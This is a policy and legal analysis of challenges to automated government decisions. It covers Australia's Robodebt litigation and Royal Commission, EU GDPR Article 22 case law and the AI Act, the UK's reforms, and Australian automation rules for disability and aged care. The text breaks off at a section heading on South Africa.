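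Officials understood that an appeal by the department would lead to a public hearing. In May 2018 one recommendation against an appeal warned that appealing would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Meanwhile the department justified its continued use of averaging by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected it, a disagreement the department had chosen not to resolve. Claimants who lost could appeal, but they had no way of knowing that hundreds of others had won.

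The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in early 2017, after heavy criticism in the press. That April, he concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Officials had misled his office about the legal advice they had received.

In 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. It must publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, and it can compel an agency to attend. Its president can send an important issue to a senior panel, whose rulings most other members must take into account. Kyrou would like to think that these powers would have led to a decisive ruling on Robodebt by March 2017, though he concedes that the department could have avoided one by offering to settle. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms give individuals an adequate way to correct errors but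 do little about the structural causes of the harm.

### The test case and the first settlement

Amato went to the Federal Court instead of the tribunal, so the government would have to defend averaging in public before a judge. It stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts on 19 November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised in September that parts of the method were unlawful. On 27 November the court made orders, agreed by both sides, stating that officials could not have been satisfied from the information before them that Amato owed the debt. The orders called their conclusion "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*.

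The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of Amato's tax refund were unlawful, and paid her $92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). The case had taken less than six months. The orders decided only Amato's debt, but the government would have struggled to defend others calculated the same way. In May 2020 it promised to refund everyone who had paid a debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

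Katherine Prygodicz and five others had meanwhile brought a class action. The government argued that it could keep money from anyone who had really been overpaid, even if it had calculated the debt unlawfully. That defense could have reopened the question of what each person had earned years earlier. The parties settled on the first day of the trial, in November 2020, for $112 million including legal costs.

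This money was mainly compensation for the time people had gone without the sums taken from them. After the main legal costs, it averaged about $260 for each of the roughly 394,000 people due a share. Another 202,000 members of the class got nothing. Many of them had sent in payslips or bank statements from which officials calculated a valid debt. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful scheme had tainted this evidence too, but Murphy thought the argument weak. He was probably right, since someone who was overpaid still owes the money even if the agency first asked for it on bad grounds. These cases also show that the department could find genuine overpayments by checking people's payslips and bank statements.

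Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". But he doubted the claimants could prove that ministers or senior officials knew it was unlawful. On the evidence then available, he preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up".

### What the Royal Commission found

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission into the scheme and obtained thousands of documents that the claimants in 2021 had not seen. The preface to her July 2023 report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

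The documents showed that people in government knew about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, approved further work on it, and less than two weeks later a draft cabinet proposal said that no change in the law was needed. The draft did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this scheme.

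Holmes found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, knew about the earlier advice but did not ask why it had changed, and so allowed the cabinet to be misled. She also found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. In her view, it was apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended, that it was unfair, cruel and probably illegal.

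Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would make it easier to contest a debt. The report recommended that Centrelink generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, and that Parliament restore the six-year limit on suing for old debts, which it had removed in 2016. The report also proposed a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

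### A second settlement, with forms to fill in

The new documents allowed claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two members of the original class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 to appeal against the first settlement. The government settled again in September 2025, for up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million.

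Beach (2026) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for administration, and $13.5 million for legal costs. A litigation funder receives $35 million of the compensation money. Beach thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 onwards, but he was judging whether the settlement was fair, and no trial has tested the allegation.

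People from whom the government took money for an averaged debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss. The exception is people whose debts, when properly recalculated, were at least as much as they had paid. They and people who never paid anything can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Anyone who wants more must submit evidence for an individual assessment, with caps of $20,000 for most distress and $50,000 for psychiatric illness. When a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, relatives and others close to that person can also claim if they have suffered a recognized psychiatric illness as a result.

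One class member objected that people in severe hardship often could not afford the medical help needed to produce such evidence. Beach considered the requirements proportionate, which seems fair for large individual claims. Registration may be the bigger obstacle. In 2021 people did not have to register to be paid, but the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) stated that they would get nothing unless they registered by 6 March 2026. Beach later admitted people who had applied by 15 May. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, less than a fifth of the 648,000 people in the original class, though some of the others were not eligible. People once again lose money if they do not answer a letter, and any compensation left over goes back to the government.

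### The anti-corruption commission's report

In a sealed chapter, Holmes had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

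The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. This does not necessarily contradict Holmes's criticism of Morrison, since a minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without being corrupt.

The commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions from the investigation and the remaining evidence would not prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt. The department's income averages could not have proved a debt even on the balance of probabilities, the lower of the two standards.

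### What the figures count

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 433,000 people, $1.763 billion | People with unlawful debts based on averaging, and the total claimed from them | Murphy |
| 381,000 people, $751 million | Those among them who paid something, and the amount collected | Murphy |
| 648,000 people | Everyone in the 2021 class action, including people whose debts rested on their own payslips | Murphy |
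| 526,000 people, 794,000 debts | People and debts in the scheme, based on the Royal Commission's report | Carney |
| $2.4 billion | Debts refunded or written off, plus the two settlements | Carney |

Carney's count of people is higher than the court's 433,000, probably because it includes some whose debts were based on averaged income until officials recalculated them from payslips. One person could also have several debts.

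The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. That figure is easy to misread because it includes about $1 billion in debt the government never collected and was never entitled to, and another $751 million it took from people and had to return. The settlements add up to $660.5 million, and the considerable cost of running the scheme and then undoing it would come on top of that.

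### Policy or software

There is a good argument that Robodebt was a failure of policy and official conduct, and that automation mattered mainly because it increased the scale. Carney cites an article by Paul Henman subtitled "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure". The software did what officials had designed it to do. In 2014, the lawyers objected to averaging itself, and their objection would have applied equally if a clerk had done the calculations. Officials then hid the problem from the cabinet and the Ombudsman and disregarded the tribunal.

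Automation still changed which people received demands. When officers had to examine each file, the department had a reason to start with the strongest cases. Once letters cost almost nothing, it could pursue weak ones too. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission also found that the automated system could not depart from its fixed rules, so it could not make allowances for somebody whose work was obviously seasonal.

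But checking was possible even with this many cases. If an officer had needed five hours to obtain and read the payroll records in each of the 433,000 cases, the work would have taken about 2.2 million hours, or some 280 full-time staff over the life of the scheme. At $100 an hour, it would have cost around $217 million, about an eighth of the amount claimed. These figures are guesses, but the true cost would have to be several times higher to exceed the amount claimed. Checking would also have eliminated many of the debts, and with them much of the saving that the government had promised in its budget.

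Putting a person in charge of each decision would not have been enough either. The officer who handled Amato's file before raising her debt had instructions to prefer the averaged income to the income she had reported.

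## Europe from 2018: a legal right to contest automated decisions

People in the European Union gained a right to contest automated decisions on 25 May 2018, when Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The article binds companies as well as public authorities, but it covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". An agency can therefore try to avoid it by giving an officer a small part in each decision, like that of the officer who left Deanna Amato two messages before applying the averaged figure.

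### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree. Stopping a benefit or demanding repayment of a debt has legal effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, treats the article as a ban on such decisions. It held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that an organization making them needs a valid exception, whether or not anyone complains.

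There are three exceptions. An organization may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, or if she has explicitly consented. In either case it must let her obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. The third exception, which matters most to public authorities, covers decisions that EU or national law authorizes. Dutch law, for example, allows automated decisions that are necessary for a public task, provided they do not involve profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

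A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not list them. The CJEU held that they must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, as well as sound statistical methods and steps to reduce and correct errors. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health records that many disability benefits depend on.

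These safeguards let a person object to a decision, but they do not determine whether the objection succeeds. She must object to the organization that made the decision, which does not have to stop collecting money in the meantime. Article 22 also does not set a rule for who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Human review alone would not have helped a Dutch parent with a small gap in her paperwork, because the reviewer would have applied the same all-or-nothing rule.

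It is less clear how much a human must do to take a decision outside Article 22. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes automated processing as processing "carried out without human intervention". Taken literally, that would let an agency avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "approve". Under stricter guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and someone who routinely applies the computer's result does not count.

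The stricter test is better, but an outsider can hardly apply it. Suppose software recommends stopping 300 people's benefits a day, and one officer must approve each recommendation. In an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds per case. If she rejects only three, she may be approving the rest without checking them, or the software may be right 99 percent of the time. The people affected cannot tell which, because they see only a letter with an officer's name on it. Even with the agency's internal records, the parties in Michigan disagreed about whether an employee or the program had decided Hyon Pak's case.

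### The score that banks almost always followed

The CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA case, named after the German credit agency involved, concerned a woman identified in court papers as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

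If SCHUFA was right, no one had to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the bank, which had made one, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018, lost, and went to court. The German judges asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

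The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the organization that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Treating the score as only a preparatory step would have left a gap in protection and made Article 22 easy to circumvent.

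After the ruling, an organization is less able to avoid Article 22 by having a person nominally approve each decision. Even if a bank employee signs every refusal, the scoring is itself an automated decision if the score practically determines the result. It remains unclear how heavily a lender must rely on the score to meet this test. The CJEU took its account of how banks used the scores from the German court (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Following the score in almost every case is enough, but the judges did not consider a lender that follows it 60 percent of the time.

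It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a public agency. If a benefits office stops payments in nearly every case that another body scores as high-risk, the situation closely resembles SCHUFA. An agency that scores people with its own software could argue that its officer makes the only decision and that it can explain the score itself, so the gap that worried the CJEU does not arise. A score that only triggers an investigation, as in the Dutch SyRI system, resembles the case less. But the concern about circumvention applies to all of these arrangements, and a court that takes it seriously would look at how often officers depart from the score.

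After five years, OQ still had not won outright, because the case went back to Germany for judges to decide whether German law validly authorized SCHUFA's scoring.

### The phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that fall under Article 22. The CJEU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she was judged unable to afford it in an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

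The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her an explanation, and a court upheld the order in 2019. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. When she tried to enforce the court's decision, the city of Vienna said the company had already done enough, although it had given her no further information.

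An expert appointed by the next court thought the company should give CK much more information: the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert thought the company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

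The CJEU held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The main purpose of the explanation is to let a person state her view and contest the decision, which she cannot do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

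In a hypothetical case, a company requires 500 points for a contract, and a woman has 480 after losing 40 because of the district she lives in. The company tells her that she would have passed with an address elsewhere. This is far more useful to her than a page of formulas, because if she moved last year and the company still has her old address, she can correct it and get the contract.

But if the address is right, the explanation does not help her show that the 40-point deduction is unjustified. For that she needs data on how often people in her district fail to pay. The expert's list of scores would not have contained everything she needed, but it would have helped her check whether the company applied its rule consistently. The CJEU's standard will usually help someone whose record is wrong more than someone whose record is correct but who was judged by a bad formula, like Idaho's.

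The ruling is firmer about trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that relies on secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. Houston's teachers and Eric Loomis had no equivalent right to have someone independent examine the information withheld from them.

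A public authority may also have a defense under legislation that restricts the right of access, which the GDPR allows for purposes including taxation and social security. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact, so a law that exempted all fraud-detection software would be open to challenge.

### Logs, oversight and explanations under the AI Act

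The AI Act, an EU regulation passed in 2024, applies even when a human makes the final decision. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Four of its articles could help someone challenge such a decision.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically while it runs. Article 14 requires its designers to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organization using the system, which the act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people that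 it is using the system in decisions about them.

Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation if a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system and she considers that the decision has seriously harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly set out the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the article does not contain the word "solely", an officer's signature would not defeat her claim, though it might defeat a claim under Article 22. Article 86 does not entitle her to human review or a new decision.

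The logs may also lack the information she needs. Under Article 12, they are meant to help detect risks and monitor how the system performs, and the act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. A log could show that a benefits system ran at 02:14 and returned "ineligible" without showing which documents it had used. Article 26 also requires agencies to keep logs for only six months. Dutch parents received demands to repay benefits from up to five years earlier, and by then an agency that kept logs for the minimum period could have deleted every relevant entry.

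Most of the systems that caused the earlier scandals might not count as AI under the act. The act's definition excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, which seems to describe MiDAS, Robodebt and Horizon. The Dutch risk model, which the tax office had trained on examples, would probably be covered, but it selected people for checking, so its makers could dispute that it assessed eligibility. Article 22 is broader in this respect, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

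The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for public benefits, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The duty to tell people about the system is among those that would get fixed dates under the provisional deal Parliament and the Council reached in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

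Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three articles, and that chapter was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Someone could therefore argue that she already has the right to an explanation. An agency would probably answer that the right depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so relying on it before December 2027 would be unwise. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems that were already in use.

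The delay was partly to give standards bodies time to finish their work. According to Data Protection Report, a company that follows the official standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. This presumption saves regulators from examining every product from scratch, but it could make it harder to argue that a system's logs or oversight were inadequate. Unlike the English presumption about computer records, it concerns the system's compliance with the act, not the accuracy of any particular output.

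### Proposals to loosen the ban, and Britain's decision to do so

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" of amendments to EU law, including a rewritten Article 22. The new version would have stated when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this abandoned the structure of a ban with limited exceptions. The exceptions stayed much the same, so the immediate effect might have been small, but judges could have found it harder to decide doubtful cases in the individual's favor.

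The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that their first compromise dropped it. The Council's April paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the ban but clarified that, under the exception for contracts, automation could be "necessary" even if a human could have made the same decision. This clarification matters much more to banks and insurers than to a benefits agency, which normally relies on legislation.

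A less noticed part of the omnibus, on access requests, could matter more to people fighting an agency. The Commission wanted to let organizations refuse requests that people abuse "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and to lower the burden of proof for organizations claiming that a request is excessive. Someone who wants her file to dispute a debt arguably has another purpose. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would instead require the organization to demonstrate an abusive intention. That wording is safer for her, because wanting evidence for an appeal is hardly abusive.

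None of this is law yet, so the original Article 22 remains in force in the EU. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Parliament still had none on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

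Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government's description of the new rules as a "more permissive framework".

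An organization in Britain can now generally automate a significant decision if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides four safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. For example, a public body automating refusals of a disability benefit using medical records would still need legal authority and a reason of substantial public interest, unless the claimant had explicitly consented.

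The British law is clearer than Article 22 about humans who are involved in a decision only in name. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the amended section of the Data Protection Act 2018 for police and other law enforcement bodies, uses the same definition. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The rules should therefore still apply when an officer approves every output without looking at it. But ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could weaken the test.

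The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the changes in March 2026, with a consultation ending on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The ICO summarizes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). The draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), adds advice on how to tell whether a decision falls under the new articles. This advice is needed because the ICO's accompanying impact assessment reports evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

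The move from a ban to a right to contest leaves more of the work to the individual, because a ban protects even people who never open the letter. A right to contest mainly helps those who use it, and few of Chicago's wrongly ticketed drivers contested their tickets. British organizations must still provide the safeguards unasked, and the ICO can act against those that do not. But an organization can provide all four safeguards, be wrong about thousands of people who do not reply, and still comply with these particular rules.

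### Who must prove what

The GDPR requires organizations to be able to show that they follow its principles, including that personal data must be accurate. Someone in Amato's position therefore has a good argument that if an agency records that she earned $949.05 in a fortnight, it should be able to show that she did. But the GDPR governs how the agency uses her data. Benefits law determines whether she owes a debt, and national rules determine who has to prove it. A court could find that the agency failed to explain its calculation and still leave the debt in place.

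EU legislators dealt more directly with the burden of proof in two directives, which are laws that each member state must write into its own legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new Product Liability Directive passed, and it treats software as a product. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

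| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a person could sue | Anyone at fault, including the organization using the system | Mainly the manufacturer; sometimes an importer or seller |
| What she had to prove, unless a presumption helped | Fault, harm and the links between them | A defect, harm and the link between them |
| Disclosure of evidence | From makers and users of high-risk AI, if her claim was plausible | From the defendant, if her claim is plausible |
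| If the defendant withheld evidence | Court presumes a breach of duty | Court presumes a defect |
| Harm covered | Whatever national law compensates | Injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property; loss of data |

The Product Liability Directive also requires a court to presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes the claimant's case excessively difficult to prove and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can then rebut the presumption with evidence. This is almost the reverse of the English presumption that computers work correctly.

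Yet few people challenging a public authority will benefit, because they have usually lost money and the directive does not compensate purely financial losses. A parent who had to repay a year's childcare benefit could not claim the money under the directive, even if she could prove that a software fault caused the demand. The directive also does not compensate discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. Someone who became clinically depressed because of a false debt could try to sue, but she would have to show that the software was not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The presumptions would help her if they applied, but this would still be difficult to show if the software had done exactly what the agency ordered.

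She would usually have to sue the supplier rather than the benefits office, because the office bought the system and did not manufacture it. Michigan's plaintiffs did pursue the companies that built MiDAS, but most of their losses were financial. Because the directive provides only compensation, even if she won, she would still need to appeal to get the agency's decision canceled.

The withdrawn directive would have reached further because it covered organizations that used AI, and the Commission intended it to apply to claims against the state. But it too offered only damages, and a claimant would normally have had to show fault. It was also not meant to cover harm from a human assessment in which the AI had only provided information or advice. A public authority whose officer signed the decision could have relied on that limit, which would have reopened the dispute over how much the officer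 had actually contributed.

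## Since 2023: new rules for government automation, and more automation

Australia had no general law on automated decisions when the Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023. The commission asked the government to consider legislating a consistent framework for automation in public services (recommendation 17.1) and proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (17.2). The government accepted both recommendations. Three years later it had not carried them out, according to a speech by the independent MP Kate Chaney reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Parliament had meanwhile widened the power to automate decisions about disability support.

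### From two recommendations to a rival bill

Recommendation 17.1 was easy to accept because it only asked the government to consider legislation. In November 2024, the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper, in which it asked, among other things, whether agencies should tell people when they have used automation and how people should be able to challenge the result. The Human Technology Institute (2025) at the University of Technology Sydney answered these questions in a submission. In the institute's May 2026 submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) pointed out that the department had still published no findings.

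Meanwhile, automation had grown piecemeal. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions under an Australian act, many without safeguards. They also list recent failures. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support under a partly automated compliance system. National auditors estimated that the system for calculating pensions had underpaid people by $1.33 billion and overpaid them by $3.67 billion over three years. The overpayments matter here because an agency may later ask people to repay them.

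People will find it hard to challenge automation that nobody has disclosed. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner reported on the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none had published a policy on it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. From 10 December 2026, organizations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain computer-made decisions in their privacy policies, according to Mondaq. This will help journalists and lawyers more than someone with a debt letter, who would have to find the policy and work out whether it applied to her.

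In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for automated decisions, as one of five priorities for AI safety. Chaney did not wait for it. On 7 September she introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which would apply one set of rules to all federal agencies. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the policy paper on which she based the bill, set out what she wanted it to require:

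- **Notice.** An agency would tell people that it had used automation and give them reasons in plain English, with a technical explanation on request. The government would also publish a register of its systems and the results of tests done before launch.
- **Human oversight.** For high-risk decisions, such as cancelling a benefit, an official would have to check the result and could override it.
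- **Review.** People could get a quick internal review of a high-risk decision, then merits review by an outside body that could make the decision again itself, without using the software.

The proposal covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI. The government's existing policy on AI, last updated in December 2025, has mandatory requirements but does not cover programs like the one behind Robodebt. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a website that tracks the Australian parliament, the bill would also generally forbid agencies from automating discretionary judgments.

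A duty to publish tests would have helped with Robodebt, because the department would have had to compare averaged incomes with real payslips for at least a sample of people, and the errors would have been obvious. The other safeguards look less useful in that case. Deanna Amato never received her letter, so a line in it about automation would not have reached her. A power to override the average would have made little difference while officers were instructed to prefer it. Merits review already existed, and the department disregarded it.

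The bill is unlikely to pass. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists it as still before parliament and records no votes on it. The government probably won't support it, according to a news report summarized in Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said the department was still consulting to ensure its own framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

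### Discretion by computer in disability insurance

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government argued that the scheme was growing faster than anyone had foreseen in 2013 and that this growth threatened its long-term survival. The government's 2026 bill would restrict eligibility, reduce some funding and let the agency that runs the scheme automate more of its work.

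The government justified automation on grounds of speed, saying the provisions would help the agency to provide "high quality, efficient and timely services". It gave low-value, routine claims as an example. The argument is reasonable for claims like these. Someone waiting for the agency to reimburse a taxi fare gains nothing from having an official read the receipt, and officials who don't have to process such claims have more time for difficult cases.

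The text covered much more than taxi fares. Under the proposed section 59B(4), the agency's chief executive could use computer programs for actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this. They contrast such actions with granting a benefit to everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A program can check the list as well as a person can, because there is only one right answer. But somebody has to weigh a particular woman's circumstances to decide how much help she needs to live safely at home, because that question has no single right answer.

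They would still let a program exercise discretion when the result clearly benefits the person. There is a good case for this exception, because approving a doubtful claim loses the public some money, while refusing a sound one leaves a disabled person without care and having to work out how to object. An agency could therefore automate approvals, send every possible refusal to an official, and keep much of the gain in speed.

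The bill also weakened review. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher explained the change in an article for their university, UTS (2026). Normally, a person can have a more senior officer review an important NDIS decision. For automated decisions, the bill replaced this right with a power for the chief executive to intervene at their discretion, so the person could not insist on a review. Santow and Sacher noted that in immigration, where a similar power takes the place of internal review, officials use it only in highly exceptional cases.

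Parliament amended the bill before passing it on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent reviewer will examine the new law in 2029, including its effect on rights of review and appeal. The government's summaries of its July and August amendments include nothing that narrowed the power to automate discretion or restored ordinary review. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force, although many of its changes start later.

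Senators did more for people who face debts. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agency must first tell a participant that a debt exists and why. The participant then has 28 days to respond. After that, the agency must say whether it intends to recover the money, and explain how and why it reached that decision. It can also waive debts of up to $500, up from $200, when they would cost too much to collect.

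But the participant must still keep records of her supports and payments for three years, and the scheme's website, NDIS (2026), warns that people may have to repay funding if they cannot show that they used it correctly. Suppose she pays a carer $200 a week and has a 98 percent chance of keeping each week's invoice. Over three years she would lose about three of the 156, leaving $600 without an invoice, just above the limit for a waiver. The August amendments lighten her burden of proof by letting her offer other evidence that she received the service, perhaps a message from the carer, but the burden remains hers.

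The new rules on participants who do not respond are better. The agency can suspend a participant's plan if she does not respond, but it must first try to reach her at least five times by her preferred means of contact, with three to four months between the first and last attempts. Attempts made while she is in hospital or homeless do not count. Under Robodebt, two phone calls about a day apart were enough for the government to raise a debt against Amato.

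### The aged care tool

The government had already automated funding decisions in aged care. A human assessor visits an older person and records their needs, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool then sets the funding level. The health department introduced the tool in July 2024 and made it mandatory in November 2025. Assessors had to accept its result even when they thought it was wrong.

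The argument for such a tool is that two people with the same needs should get the same support whichever assessor visits them. Chaney concedes that the tool may improve both consistency and efficiency. If assessors could change the result at will, some of the old variation would return, and they would face pressure to be generous to the person they were assessing. An agency can deal with that by recording each override, requiring reasons and checking a sample. It could also use the overrides to find where the tool goes wrong.

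According to Chaney, relying on press reports, reviewers could not change the result either. They could only reassess the person and enter the new answers, and a review could take up to 90 days. A new assessment can correct wrong answers, but not a fault in the tool's formula, like the one in Idaho's care budgets.

Her paper describes a similar limit in the automated plans the NDIS is expected to use. A participant could apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal for merits review, but the tribunal could not replace the decision. It could only send the case back for another assessment and another run of the program.

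By spring 2026 the department had received 834 requests for review of the tool's results. This count is a poor measure of how often the tool was wrong, because frail people may not ask for a review and some who do ask will have been assessed correctly. Demand for help from advocacy services had also risen by half since the tool was introduced, according to Brennan and colleagues. The Commonwealth Ombudsman confirmed in April that his office was investigating. The Senate then passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' professional judgment instead of replacing it. The lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it in July.

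The government partly gave way before September. Kate Chaney MP complained in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the announcement of her own bill, that the "eleventh hour fix" applied only to results that are "clearly incorrect". Read literally, that phrase raises the standard of proof, because an assessor who thinks it 60 percent likely that a package is too small would have to leave the program's result in place, even though she has met the person.

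### A bank deposit in South Africa

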